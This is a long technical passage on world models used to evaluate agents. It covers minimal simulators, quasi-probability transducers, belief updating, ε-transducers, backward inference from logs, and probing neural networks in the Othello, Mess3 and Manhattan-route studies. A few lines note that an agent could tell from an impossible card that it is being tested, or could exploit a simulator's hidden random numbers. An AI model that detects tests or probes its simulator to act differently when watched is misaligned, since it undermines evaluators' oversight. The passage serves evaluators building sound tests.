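All four rows are different, and none is a mixture of the others. But rows 00 and 11 have the same sum as rows 01 and 10, so only three rows are independent. Longer sequences don't change this, because once the machine has answered, its later behaviour depends only on the question and the answer. The column for "A gives 0, then B gives 1", for example, is half the column for "A gives 0". The canonical dimension is therefore 3. The agent can never find out whether the two bits were equal, because reading one destroys the other.

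Three ordinary memory states are still not enough. To see why, we can describe any situation by two numbers, the chance that A would give 1 and the chance that B would give 1, so that each situation is a point in a square with sides of length 1. The machine starts at (0, 0). After A gives 0 it is at (0, ½), because B is now random, and after A gives 1 it is at (1, ½). Likewise, it is at (½, 0) after B gives 0 and at (½, 1) after B gives 1.

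Suppose a rival machine has three memory states. Each state gives some chance of a 1 for each question, so each state is also a point in the square. Whatever has happened so far, the rival is in each of its states with some probability, and its prediction is the average of the three points, weighted by those probabilities. Every prediction therefore lies in the triangle between the three points. To match the original, the triangle would have to contain all five points listed above. The pentagon they form covers 5/8 of the square, but the largest triangle that fits in a square covers only half. So no three-state machine can match the original, and four is the smallest number of ordinary states.

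The general form of this argument is older. *Quantum learning of classical stochastic processes* (2014) cites a theorem that a process without actions has an ordinary model exactly when its space of predictions contains a suitable polyhedral cone, which has flat sides and a finite number of edges. In the two-bit machine, the square is a slice through such a cone with four edges, and a three-state model would need a cone with three edges.

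### Weights below zero

Three states are enough if the evaluator allows *quasi-probabilities*, which are weights that add up to 1 but may be negative. Since rows 00 and 11 add up to the same as rows 01 and 10, the evaluator can delete state 11 and write it as

11 = 10 + 01 − 00

This gives the right predictions. The chance that A gives 1 is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, and the chance that B gives 1 is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1.

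For example, after A gives 1, the original machine is equally likely to be in state 10 or 11. Rewriting the ½ weight on 11 in terms of the other three states gives total weights of 1 on 10, ½ on 01 and −½ on 00. The full set of rules is below, with weights in the order (00, 10, 01) and a dash where the answer is impossible.

| Answer | From 00 | From 10 | From 01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gives 0 | (½, 0, ½) | – | (½, 0, ½) |
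| A gives 1 | – | (−½, 1, ½) | – |
| B gives 0 | (½, ½, 0) | (½, ½, 0) | – |
| B gives 1 | – | – | (−½, ½, 1) |

The machine starts with weights (1, 0, 0). If the agent asks for A and gets 0, the weights become (½, 0, ½). If it then asks for B and gets 1, only state 01 allows that answer. That state has a weight of ½, so the new weights are half of (−½, ½, 1), which is (−¼, ¼, ½). They add up to ½, which is the correct probability of the two answers together. If the agent asks for A again and gets 0, states 00 and 01 both allow the answer. Their weights add up to −¼ + ½ = ¼, which is the correct probability of the three answers together, and the predicted probabilities are never negative even though some weights are.

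Rosas and colleagues call a machine like this a *generalised transducer*. It has a matrix of real numbers A^(y|a) for each action and outcome, a starting vector v and a final vector u, and its predictions are

p(y₀, …, y_t | a₀, …, a_t) = uᵀ A^(y_t|a_t) … A^(y₀|a₀) v

In an ordinary transducer, the matrix entries are the probabilities κ, v is the starting distribution, and u is a column of ones that adds everything up.

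By their Theorem 2, a generalised transducer with d smaller than its number of states can always be reduced to a smaller one with the same interface. The evaluator does this with routine linear algebra, computing the table of predictions and using a singular value decomposition to separate its independent directions from those that contribute nothing. The independent directions become the new states, and the evaluator recalculates the matrices. In the two-bit machine, this would remove the direction that records whether the bits are equal. With a fixed start, the evaluator should also remove any directions that no history can reach. That step would bring the colour-ordered deck down to 729.

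The search for the smallest ordinary model is much less advanced. Rosas and colleagues know of no general algorithm that builds a transducer with d = n, and for some interfaces, such as that of the two-bit machine, no such transducer exists. The problem is unsolved even for hidden Markov models, which are transducers without actions. *Minimal Realization Problems for Hidden Markov Models* (2014) gives an algorithm that finds the smallest quasi-probability model from the rank of a table of sequence probabilities. The table must be large enough to reach its full rank, and it isn't clear in advance how large that is. According to *On the Realization of Hidden Markov Models and Tensor Decomposition* (2020), ordinary models are difficult because none of their probabilities can be negative. Existing methods find the smallest ordinary model in almost all cases, but they don't cover models whose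 output is a fixed function of the state. Simulators are often built this way, for example with a gauge that always shows the simulated pressure.

### What the smallest model costs

After A gives 0 and B gives 1, the three-state machine's weights, rescaled to add up to 1, are −½, ½ and 1. No computer can pick a state with probability −½, so the machine is never in one particular state, and there is no sequence of states to simulate or inspect. The evaluator can still run a test without the agent noticing anything unusual. The machine calculates the probability of each answer, which is always between 0 and 1, draws an answer, and updates all three weights.

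This is the trade-off between efficiency and interpretability that Rosas and colleagues describe. In an ordinary simulator of the plant, an evaluator can pause a test and see that valve 12 is open. In the smallest generalised version, the evaluator would see a list of weights, some negative, for states that are combinations of many valve positions. *Quantum learning of classical stochastic processes* similarly describes the coordinates of such models as having "a priori no meaning".

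The efficiency also depends on what the evaluator wants to compute. To simulate a single run of the two-bit machine with four ordinary states, a computer only needs to store the current state, which takes two bits. The three-state version can easily take more memory because it has to store several fractions. It saves work when the evaluator wants an exact probability, such as the chance of an accident over all possible runs, because the ordinary model then needs a weight for every state too, and it has more states.

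Even an ordinary reduction can remove the information an evaluator most needs. Suppose the robot can crack a pipe behind a wall, where its sensors can't detect the leak. If the leak never affects anything the robot notices, bisimulation will merge "leaking" with "not leaking", and the robot will pass its test. The evaluator can keep the two states separate by treating the leak as an extra outcome that only the evaluator sees, but this makes the model larger. The evaluator therefore has to list the harms that matter before shrinking the simulator, because the smaller version can't be used to discover new ones.

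For these reasons, Rosas and colleagues advise choosing a model by its purpose. Generalised transducers suit efficient testing, while other models are useful for studying what an agent could learn or tracing an accident to its causes.

### Shrinking the simulator for one agent

All these reductions work for any agent. An evaluator who cares about only one agent can shrink the environment further. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an environment with a single hidden bit. One action resets the bit by a fair coin toss and the other leaves it unchanged. After each action, the agent gets a noisy reading of the bit.

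Two memory states are enough to simulate this environment, but a model whose state is determined by past actions and outcomes needs infinitely many. Such a model has to track how many more 1s than 0s have come up since the last reset, because that difference determines what the readings imply about the bit, and it can grow without limit during a long run of holds. Baltieri and colleagues then connect the environment to a controller that never holds more than twice before it resets. The controller gets at most three readings per reset, so the difference stays between −3 and 3, and a finite model covers everything that can happen.

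That model contains nothing about a third hold. An evaluator who retrained the controller, or wanted to know what it would do if something disturbed its routine, might need a prediction that the model can't make. Baltieri and colleagues also warn those interpreting trained systems that a compact representation an agent learns from its own behaviour may describe only how its interaction usually goes, and not how the environment would respond to other actions.

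### Models that are almost right

The theorems of Rosas and colleagues apply only when the small model reproduces the interface exactly. Few evaluators need an exact match, and they could hardly get one for a real plant. Rosas and colleagues name approximate bisimulation and rate-distortion methods as ways to relax the requirement, but leave both to future work. They also point out that looser merging can't replace the linear reduction, because only the looser merging distorts the interface.

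Approximate bisimulation merges states that behave nearly alike. If each merger changes the chances at a single step by at most ε, the chance of any event in a test of T steps changes by at most εT, because at worst the errors add up. Suppose the evaluator replaces two kinds of bolt, which come free with probability 0.35 and 0.36, with one kind that comes free with probability 0.355. Then ε is 0.005, and over 20 steps no probability is off by more than 0.1. Over 1,000 steps the bound is 5, which is useless because probabilities can't differ by more than 1. The largest actual difference after 1,000 steps is about 0.13.

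The limit isn't always so pessimistic. Suppose the evaluator merges a wrench that strikes a spark on average once in a hundred turns with one that never does, and simulates both as never sparking. Then ε is only 0.01, but over a test of 100 turns the first wrench would strike at least one spark with probability 0.63. A merger with a small error at each step can therefore remove the event that the test was meant to detect.

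In rate-distortion methods, the evaluator limits how much information the model's state may hold, then looks for the model with the smallest average error (or limits the error and minimises the memory). This is a sensible way to choose between models of different sizes, but a model with a small average error can still be very wrong in the cases that matter. The smallest possible model of the deck has a single state and always gives red a chance of one half. It is typically off by about 7 percentage points halfway through the deck, but by 50 at the last card, because a robot that has counted the cards knows the colour for certain. That robot would see the simulator deal an impossible last card half the time, and could conclude that it was in a test.

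## Beliefs as world models: predicting ahead and tracing causes back

The counts used to simulate the deck of cards describe what the robot knows about the deck, not the order of its cards, so they are a world model built from an agent's knowledge. Such models are often larger than the smallest possible simulator, but an evaluator can read them, and they show how much an agent could learn.

### Updating a belief

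Suppose a motor has a bearing behind a cover. The bearing is either good or worn, and the robot can't see which. On each run, a worn bearing whines with probability 0.8 and a good one with probability 0.2. A run also wears out a good bearing with probability 0.1, just after the robot has listened to it. At the start, the bearing is worn with probability 0.2. (All these figures are invented.)

A *belief state* is a probability distribution over hidden states, given everything observed so far. For the bearing it comes down to one number, the probability that the bearing is worn. If an agent with belief b takes action a and gets outcome y, Bayes' rule gives its new belief:

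b′(s′) = (1/Z) Σ κ(y, s′|a, s) b(s), summed over all s

As before, κ gives the joint probability of the outcome and the next state. Dividing by Z makes the new beliefs add up to 1. Z is also the probability the agent assigned to the outcome before it happened.

The robot runs the motor and hears a whine. There are three ways this could have happened:

- The bearing was already worn: 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16.
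- It was good, whined anyway and then wore out: 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.016.
- It was good, whined anyway and stayed good: 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.144.

These add up to Z = 0.32, so the robot now believes that the bearing is worn with probability 0.176/0.32 = 0.55.

It runs the motor again and hears nothing. The same three cases now have probabilities of 0.55 × 0.2 = 0.11, 0.45 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.036 and 0.45 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.324. The first two add up to 0.146 and all three add up to Z = 0.47, so the belief falls to 0.146/0.47 = 0.31.

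The robot needed only the number 0.55 for the second update and could have forgotten the whine. The old belief, the action and the outcome always determine the new belief, so beliefs can serve as the memory states of a transducer. Rosas and colleagues prove that this transducer generates the same interface as the original, provided its first belief matches the true starting probabilities. For example, it gives a whine followed by silence a probability of 0.32 × 0.47 = 0.15, the same as a simulator that tracks the bearing itself.

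When the agent updates its beliefs, it correctly doesn't treat its own action as evidence about the bearing, because it chose that action using only what it already knew. But an observer who can't hear the motor can learn from the action. If the robot suddenly goes to find an engineer, the observer can infer that it probably heard a whine.

### The smallest model an agent could compute

Two different beliefs can lead to the same predictions. In the two-bit machine, an agent can read either bit, but the machine then replaces the other with the result of a coin toss. Suppose one agent is sure that the bits are equal and thinks 00 and 11 equally likely, while another is sure that they differ and thinks 01 and 10 equally likely. They disagree about the probability of every state, but both expect either bit to be 0 or 1 with equal probability, and whatever they read, they will agree from then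 on.

Barnett and Crutchfield (2014), in *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes*, removed such differences by leaving hidden states out of the definition. They put two histories of actions and outcomes, h and h′, in the same group if

p(future outcomes | h, future actions) = p(future outcomes | h′, future actions)

for all possible future actions and outcomes. Each group is one state of the *ε-transducer*. After each action and outcome, the longer history again belongs to exactly one group, so an agent that knows the current state can always work out the next. The comparison holds future actions fixed because the groups would otherwise depend on what the agent was likely to do next.

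An agent may need information from long ago to know which group it is in. In one of Barnett and Crutchfield's examples, a machine receives a 0 or a 1 at each step. If the number of 1s since the last 0 is even, the machine returns the new input unchanged, and if it is odd, the machine returns a random bit. An agent that remembers only the last ten steps, or even the last thousand, may be unable to tell whether the number is even if every input and output in that time was a 1. An agent that has kept track since the last 0 needs just one bit of memory to tell.

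Merging equivalent states usually gives a result that depends on the simulator the evaluator started with, as the deck of cards showed. Rosas and colleagues' Theorem 3 covers an important exception. If an agent could compute a model's state from past actions and outcomes alone, merging that model's equivalent states always produces the ε-transducer. (The theorem is slightly more general, and covers any model whose state adds nothing to what the past reveals about the future.)

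This is because, in any model of this sort that generates the interface exactly, predictions depend only on the current state. All histories that reach the same state must therefore lead to the same predictions and belong to the same group. If several states belong to one group, they behave identically, so bisimulation merges them. This leaves one state per group, whatever model the evaluator started with.

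The theorem limits what any agent could learn through the interface. An agent's memory, whether network activations or a list of notes, is also computed from its past, and any random numbers the agent adds contain no information about the world. So the agent may forget useful things or remember useless ones, but it can't predict the future better than the ε-transducer does.

Suppose one robot thinks a whine comes from a bearing, another thinks it comes from a belt, and both explanations fit the interface exactly. If both robots predict perfectly, an evaluator who merges equivalent beliefs will get the same model from each. The interface therefore determines what a perfect predictor expects, but not what it thinks the cause is.

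A simulator's state, however, can contain more about the future than any agent could know. Rosas and colleagues describe an extreme case that they call Sunef the prophet, a counterpart to Funes, who can't forget. This simulator draws the outcomes of every possible sequence of actions at the start, then looks them up as needed. An agent that gained access to that state could predict better than the ε-transducer, because it would have information from outside the interface. If an agent kept guessing the two-bit machine's coin tosses correctly, an evaluator should therefore suspect that the agent had found the simulator's random numbers.

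### The price of a readable model

When the two-bit machine starts with both bits at 0, its ε-transducer has five states. In one, the agent hasn't asked anything yet and knows both bits. The other four are the possible combinations of the agent's latest question and its answer, because nothing earlier affects what happens next.

| Model of the two-bit machine | States | What the current state describes |
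|---|---|---|
| Smallest model with quasi-probabilities | 3 | weights, some of them negative, with no direct meaning |
| Smallest ordinary transducer | 4 | the actual value of each bit |
| ε-transducer | 5 | what an agent could know about the bits |

Suppose an agent reads A, bets that B is 0, and loses. In the four-state simulator, an evaluator can see that B was 1 when the agent placed the bet, which makes the bet look like a mistake. In the five-state model, the evaluator can see that the agent had no way of knowing B and had an even chance of winning. The evaluator therefore needs the five-state model to separate bad judgment from bad luck.

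The count of five states assumes a known start. Barnett and Crutchfield usually assume an infinitely long past, which leaves out the opening state and gives four. For the deck of cards, a readable model needs no extra states, because the deck's ε-transducer is already the smallest exact model.

An agent's actions determine how much of this memory it uses. If it keeps choosing a bit at random, it spends equal time in each of the four later states, so it needs two bits of memory to keep track. If it only asks for A, the answer is always 0 and it has nothing to remember. Barnett and Crutchfield measure this memory by the entropy of the states. They give the example of a machine that returns 1 only if its current and previous inputs are both 0. This machine needs one bit of memory when the inputs are coin tosses and none when every input is 1.

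### When the model needs infinitely many states

The bearing has two hidden states, but its ε-transducer has infinitely many. If the robot hears nothing on run after run, its belief that the bearing is worn goes from 0.200 to 0.153, then 0.139, then 0.135. Each silence is evidence that the bearing is good, but each run might also have worn it out. The belief approaches 2/15, or about 0.133, where these effects balance, but never reaches it. Each of these beliefs gives a slightly different chance of a whine on the next run, so no two can be merged into one state.

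*Divergent Predictive States* (2021) reports that for hidden Markov models, which have no actions, tracking beliefs about the hidden states generally takes infinitely many states, unless an observer can already follow the hidden state exactly. According to *Ambiguity Rate of Hidden Markov Processes* (2021), the set of possible beliefs is generally uncountable and fractal. Each outcome changes the belief by its own rule, and applying these rules in every possible order produces detail at every scale.

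A belief about three hidden states consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, so we can draw it as a point in a triangle. *Discovering Causal Structure with Reproducing-Kernel Hilbert Space ε-Machines* (2020) studies a simple three-state process. Beliefs about its hidden state form a Sierpinski gasket, a triangle with ever smaller triangular holes. The paper's algorithm recovered this pattern from the outcomes alone. An evaluator with long records but no simulator might therefore be able to estimate an ε-transducer, though a plant is far more complex than a three-state process.

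Much of this detail makes little practical difference. The robot expects a whine with probability 0.281 when its belief is 0.135, and with probability 0.280 at the limit of 0.133. If an evaluator rounded every belief about the bearing to the nearest hundredth, 101 states would be enough, and the predictions would barely change. Rounding helps much less in a large plant, because a belief about 30 hidden valves can require a probability for each of a billion combinations.

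An agent with finite memory can't track infinitely many beliefs exactly, so the ε-transducer describes an ideal predictor. A robot that remembers only the last sound treats a whine followed by silence the same as two silences, although the correct beliefs are 0.31 and 0.14. A robot trained on a sturdier motor might update its beliefs using the wrong wear rate. A robot that never has to do anything about the bearing has no reason to track it.

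Rosas and colleagues argue that an optimal predictor's beliefs must eventually reduce to the ε-transducer, and they point to belief-like structures that researchers have found in trained transformers. They don't show that an agent trained to earn rewards will become an optimal predictor. An evaluator can use the ε-transducer to rule out knowledge that the agent couldn't have got through the interface, but has to examine the agent to find out whether it has the knowledge it could have got.

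### Running a simulator backwards

Suppose that after the two runs, the first with a whine and the second silent, a technician opens the cover and finds a worn bearing. The owners want to know whether the bearing was worn before the robot started or wore out while the robot was using it. Rosas and colleagues call this kind of question *reverse interpretability*. They hope evaluators will use it to find tipping points, and states that tend to lead to accidents.

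An evaluator could try to answer the question by running the simulator in reverse, from each state to the one before it. Bayes' rule gives the probabilities for a backward step:

κᴿ(y, s|a, s′) = [ P(s|a) / P(s′|a) ] × κ(y, s′|a, s)

P(s|a) is the chance of being in state s before the step, and P(s′|a) is the chance of being in s′ after it.

For example, suppose the motor runs at every step. The chance that the bearing is worn is 0.2 before the first run and 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28 after it. If we ignore the sound, a bearing that is worn after the first run was already worn before it with probability (0.2/0.28) × 1 = 0.71, and wore out during it with probability (0.8/0.28) × 0.1 = 0.29.

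The formula always gives valid probabilities, but chaining the backward steps doesn't always reproduce the original interface. By Rosas and colleagues' Theorem 4, it does so exactly when

p(s_t | s_{t+1}, all actions) = p(s_t | s_{t+1}, a_t)

at every step. In other words, once we know the later state and the action that led to it, the rest of the robot's actions must tell us nothing more about the earlier state. The motor that always runs meets this condition because the robot has no choice of action. Any simulator whose hidden states are unaffected by the agent's actions meets it too.

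Some simulators meet the condition even though actions change the state. Suppose a robot can move the top card of a deck to the bottom, or the bottom card to the top. The new order and the move determine the old order, so the evaluator can undo any sequence of moves. But few parts of a plant work like this. Rosas and colleagues show that if every action is possible in every state, and the later state and the action always determine the earlier state, then each action must have only one possible result, which rules out random wear.

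They also say that the deck stops being reversible if the robot can shuffle it. This is true if the deck starts in a known order, because an evaluator who wants to know the order before a shuffle must then know whether the robot had already shuffled the deck. If the deck starts in a random order, every order is equally likely at every step whatever the robot does, so the deck stays reversible.

The bearing no longer meets the condition once the robot can leave the motor off. Suppose the bearing wears only when the motor runs, and that it is worn after an eleventh step in which the motor ran. If the motor was off for the first ten steps, the probability that the bearing was already worn before the eleventh is 0.71, as in the calculation above. If the motor ran for all ten, the probability is 0.96. A backward step that uses only the later state and the latest action can't give both answers.

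Rosas and colleagues give the example of a *delay channel*, which returns the action the agent took one step earlier. A gauge that shows the robot's previous valve setting is one such channel. The simulator only has to store one setting to run forwards, but to run backwards it would have to display a setting before it reached the action that chose it.

### Working out the past from the record

When reversal fails, the evaluator can still work backwards using the complete list of actions, which supplies the missing information. Rosas and colleagues' Theorem 5 shows how to do this with ordinary forward probabilities. The evaluator makes a table ρ of the probability of each pair of first and last states, given everything the robot did and observed.

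Write T^(y|a) for the matrix with κ(y, s′|a, s) in row s′ and column s, and D for the matrix with the starting probabilities on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. For the two runs,

ρ = T^(silence|run) T^(whine|run) D / N

where N is the sum of all the entries before dividing. The result is:

| | Worn at the start | Good at the start | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worn at the end | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.31 |
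| Good at the end | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Total | 0.21 | 0.79 | 1 |

The row totals give the robot's current belief, the same 0.31 as before, and the column totals give its belief about the start. The whine and the silence almost cancel out, so the probability that the bearing was worn at the start has risen only from 0.20 to 0.21.

The technician's discovery rules out the second row. The remaining probabilities are 0.21 for a bearing that was already worn and 0.10 for one that wore out during the runs, so the bearing was already worn with probability 0.68 (using unrounded figures). The evaluator can split the other 0.32 into 0.07 for a bearing that wore out during the first run and 0.25 for one that wore out during the second. The second run is more likely because a bearing worn out by the first would probably have whined on the second.

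An evaluator who only wants to know about the start can multiply each state's starting probability by the chance that the state would produce the whole record, then rescale the results to add up to 1. This avoids computing the whole table, which would have a trillion entries for a simulator with a million states.

The calculation assumes that the starting state is independent of the robot's later actions. That would be false if the robot had heard the motor before the record began and chosen to run it because it sounded healthy. The bearing would then be less likely to have been worn at the start than the figure of 0.2 implies, and the evaluator would blame its earlier condition too much. This problem can easily arise when a log begins partway through a robot's work.

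A probable earlier state isn't necessarily a cause of the accident. To check whether it was, the evaluator can run the simulator forwards from a different start. If someone had fitted a good bearing before the first run, it would have been worn after two runs with probability 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. A bearing that was already worn would certainly still have been worn, so its condition at the start made a large difference. All of this depends on the evaluator's simulator having the right wear rate.

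The calculation also takes the robot's actions as given, so it can't explain why the robot ran the motor again after the whine. The robot may have given a 0.55 probability that the bearing was worn and decided to risk another run, or it may have ignored the sound, and the record would be the same in either case.

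## Reading what a network represents about its environment

If a neural network controls the robot that ran its motor again after a whine, an observer with access to the network can look inside it for signs that the robot took the sound into account.

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, each of which computes a list of numbers, called *activations*, from the list before it. The activations are unlabelled, and a feature of the environment, such as a bearing, need not have its own number. Davies and Khakzar (2024) note in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* that networks spread a single feature over many numbers, and that a single number can respond to several unrelated features.

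### Probes and interventions

A *probe* is a small model trained to read a chosen property off a network's activations. An observer who wanted to read the condition of the bearing would take four steps:

1. Run the robot in many situations where someone has checked the bearing, and record the activations each time with the label "good" or "worn".
2. Train the probe on most of these records to predict the label from the activations.
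3. Test the probe on the remaining records.
4. Change the activations until the probe reports the opposite condition, let the network finish its computation, and see whether the robot acts as if the bearing had changed.

The last step, the *intervention*, is necessary because an accurate probe shows only that the information is present. The sound of the motor passes through the network, so a probe might detect a whine in the activations even if nothing the robot does depends on it.

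The simplest probes are *linear*, meaning they compute a weighted sum. Suppose a network has two activations, x₁ and x₂, and the probe outputs "worn" when 2x₁ − x₂ is above zero and "good" otherwise. If the activations are 1 and 3, the sum is −1 and the probe outputs "good". Adding the probe's weights, 2 and −1, to the activations changes them to 3 and 2, which raises the sum to 4 and changes the output to "worn". If the robot then goes to find an engineer instead of running the motor, its decision depends on what the probe reads.

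A *nonlinear* probe is itself a small neural network. It can read more complicated encodings, but it may also compute some of what the observer attributes to the network being studied. Davies and Khakzar give an extreme example, in which engineers attach a language model to an already trained image-recognition network and train the language model to write captions. The language model fits the definition of a probe, but it has clearly learned to write captions itself, rather than revealing that the image-recognition network could.

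### A board from a list of moves

The best-known use of these methods is a 2022 experiment on the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of its own colour, and the trapped discs change colour. Working out what is on the board from the moves alone therefore requires following the whole game.

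In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer, the kind of network used in most language models, to predict the next move in a game of Othello from the earlier ones. Their network, Othello-GPT, had eight layers with 512 activations per move. Its only input was the names of the squares played, and nobody told it the rules or that there was a board. One version learned from 20 million games of random legal moves and another from about 110,000 championship games. The first version's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time and the second's 5.17%, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. Memorised games can't explain this, because a network trained without any games that began with one particular opening move, out of the four possible, still had an error rate of 0.02% on games it had never seen.

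They then trained probes to report whether each square was black, white or empty. The table gives the error rate in the best layer.

| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

Probing the untrained network helps check whether the probe computes the board itself. The untrained network's activations still carry some trace of the moves, so a probe that could compute the board from the moves should have had some success. But on the untrained network, the nonlinear probe did barely better than the linear one. This is some evidence that the probe doesn't compute the board, but it isn't conclusive, because training might rearrange the information about the moves into a form from which a probe can easily do so. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still raises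 the possibility that the probe computed the board.

The intervention is harder to explain that way. Li and colleagues chose one square and repeatedly adjusted the activations until the probe's output for that square changed to a different disc. They had to do this in every layer from the fourth onwards, because later layers otherwise tended to restore the original disc using information from earlier moves. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The intervention reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12 over 1,000 cases, and from 2.59 to 0.06 over another 1,000 in which no legal game could produce the altered board.

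The probe had learned only what was on each square, not which moves were legal, so the network's later layers must have computed the legal moves for the board with the changed disc. They did this even for impossible boards, which never occur in training.

The same method can explain a single prediction. Li and colleagues changed the represented state of each square in turn and measured how much this lowered the probability of a given move. In the network trained on random games, the squares that mattered were nearly always the ones that made the move legal. An evaluator could change the represented position of each valve in the robot's network to find which ones affected its decision to open a pipe.

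### Mine and yours

The linear probes did poorly because of how the discs were labelled. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, labelled each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it was ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). With these labels, a linear probe classified 99.6% of squares correctly in the best layer, compared with 75% when the labels were black and white.

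A black disc is "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next, so to read its colour from the network, a probe has to combine who owns the disc with whose turn it is. A linear probe can't do this because it only computes a weighted sum. An observer who had tried only linear probes for black and white might have concluded that the network had no usable representation of the board.

With the right labels, the intervention is a single addition, as in the example with two activations. Flipping a disc this way left an average of 0.10 errors instead of 2.72, and removing a disc left 0.02 instead of 2.73. Because a linear probe can compute so little, these results also make it much less likely that the probe was computing the board state itself instead of reading it from the network.

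At 99.6% accuracy per square, about 23% of boards would still have at least one wrong square if errors were independent.

The network also doesn't always seem to need the board. Nanda and colleagues compared the first layer that gave the correct legal moves with the first that gave a fully correct board. From about the middle of the game, the correct moves often appeared in an earlier layer, so the network can't have derived them from the complete board. They suspect that it uses shortcuts late in the game, when few squares are empty and most of those are legal. Changing the represented board still changed its predictions in these positions, with an average of only 0.112 errors, so the board and the shortcuts probably both contribute. A successful intervention therefore shows that a representation affects behaviour, but other parts of the network may affect the same behaviour without using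 it.

### Whether the intervention assumes its conclusion

Richens and colleagues object that this kind of test risks circular reasoning. Researchers say that an agent has a world model if its behaviour changes appropriately when they change the state it represents. But an earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt shows that an agent that responds well to enough changes must already have a causal model, so assuming that an agent responds this way already assumes that it has a model.

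The objection is strongest when an observer assumes the response without measuring it. Someone who reads "worn" in the robot's activations and concludes that it will fetch an engineer has assumed that the robot acts on what it represents. In the Othello experiments, however, the researchers measured the response. If the later layers had not used the represented board, the average error would have stayed at about 2.7.

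The objection still limits what a successful intervention shows. The experiments changed one square and checked the next move, so they support a causal model only for changes of that kind. They don't show that the network would respond correctly if ten squares were changed, or that it could predict the board three moves ahead. A failed intervention doesn't rule out a model either, since a network might represent the board correctly but use that representation poorly.

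### Beliefs inside a transformer

In Othello, the list of moves determines the board, but a robot listening to a covered motor can only estimate the condition of its bearing. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a transformer represents such estimates.

They generated training data from small hidden Markov models, which produce symbols according to a hidden state. One of these, called Mess3, has three hidden states and produces the symbols A, B and C. The correct belief states for all sequences of symbols form a fractal in a triangle, like those of the three-state process described earlier. The researchers therefore had an intricate pattern to look for when they examined the network.

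The transformer saw only the symbols and learned to predict the next one. For every input sequence, Shai and colleagues recorded the 64 activations in the final layer, a, and calculated the correct belief, b. They then used linear regression to find the fixed table of weights W and constant c that made

b ≈ Wa + c

as accurate as possible. The mean squared error was about 0.0004, so a typical error was roughly 0.02, and the resulting points reproduced the fractal.

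A regression that combines 64 activations might produce almost any shape in a triangle. To rule this out, Shai and colleagues fitted it on only 20% of the data and found a similar error on the other 80%. They also shuffled the beliefs, so that each sequence was paired with another sequence's belief. The regression then put every point near the centre of the triangle, although the shuffled beliefs still formed the same fractal. The pattern also appeared gradually during training, so it didn't come from the network's design.

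A second process shows that the network can represent more than it needs to predict the next bit. The process repeatedly generates two random bits, then a third that is 0 if they match and 1 if they differ. The first bit doesn't help predict the second, but it is needed to predict the third. An ideal predictor of this process has 36 different beliefs, many of which give the same probabilities for the next bit.

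Here no single layer, including the final one, represented the beliefs well, but the activations of all layers together did. An observer who probed only the last layer would have missed most of the representation. Shai and colleagues measured the distance between each pair of beliefs in the network's representation. The distances between the correct beliefs accounted for 95% of the variation in these distances, while differences in the next prediction accounted for only 31%.

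This method could show an evaluator that a robot gives a probability of 0.55 to a worn bearing, where an ordinary probe would report only "worn". But the experiment didn't include an intervention on the network, and Shai and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown that the network uses these beliefs or updates them by anything like Bayes' rule. They also cite a hand-built transformer that solves the task with three bits without representing beliefs in this linear form, so the absence of such a pattern wouldn't show that a network had no beliefs.

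The processes also had only three to five hidden states. A belief about a real environment would need more numbers than a network has activations, so the network could only represent it in compressed form. The researchers could calculate the correct beliefs only because they had written the processes themselves.

### Routes through Manhattan

A network can pass the usual tests and still have an incoherent world model. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) begins with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until all are full. If the board has 1,000 rows, a program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions. The fact that a network usually makes legal moves is therefore weak evidence that it has a world model.

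Their tests use longer continuations. If two sequences lead to the same state, the network should allow the same continuations after both, and if they lead to different states, it should recognise continuations that are possible after only one. An ε-transducer uses the same idea to define its states, grouping histories by what can follow them.

Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on routes between the start and end points of taxi rides in Manhattan, using a map of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 street segments. Each route consisted of the start, the destination and a list of compass directions. They trained some networks only on shortest routes, some on shortest routes computed after randomly changing the street lengths, and some on random walks.

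| Training routes | Next turn legal | Linear probe finds the junction | Same state treated alike | True differences recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | nearly 100% | 91% | 10% | 20% |
| Shortest, altered lengths | nearly 100% | 92% | 5% | 24% |
| Random walks | nearly 100% | 99% | 50% | 100% |

The network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route for 97% of new start-destination pairs. But when two routes led to the same junction on the way to the same destination, it allowed the same continuations after both only about 10% of the time.

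The last column of the table is a partly unfair test of the networks trained on shortest routes. A network with a perfect map that proposed only shortest routes would also reject many legal continuations, and so miss true differences between states. But this can't explain the low scores for treating the same state alike, because the best way forward from a junction doesn't depend on how the driver got there. The current junction could be read from the activations, but the networks' later choices evidently also depended on the route leading to it.

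Vafa and colleagues also drew the map implied by the routes from the network trained on random walks. The map contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. As a control, they took correct routes and added random errors at the network's error rate. The map from these routes was much closer to the real one, so the network's mistakes weren't just random errors.

The researchers tested the practical effect by forcing detours. At some turns, they replaced the network's choice with the legal turn it ranked lowest, always leaving a way to reach the destination. The network trained on altered street lengths completed 64% of its routes with detours at 1% of turns, but only 4% with detours at 10%. The network trained on random walks still completed about half its routes with detours at 75% of turns.

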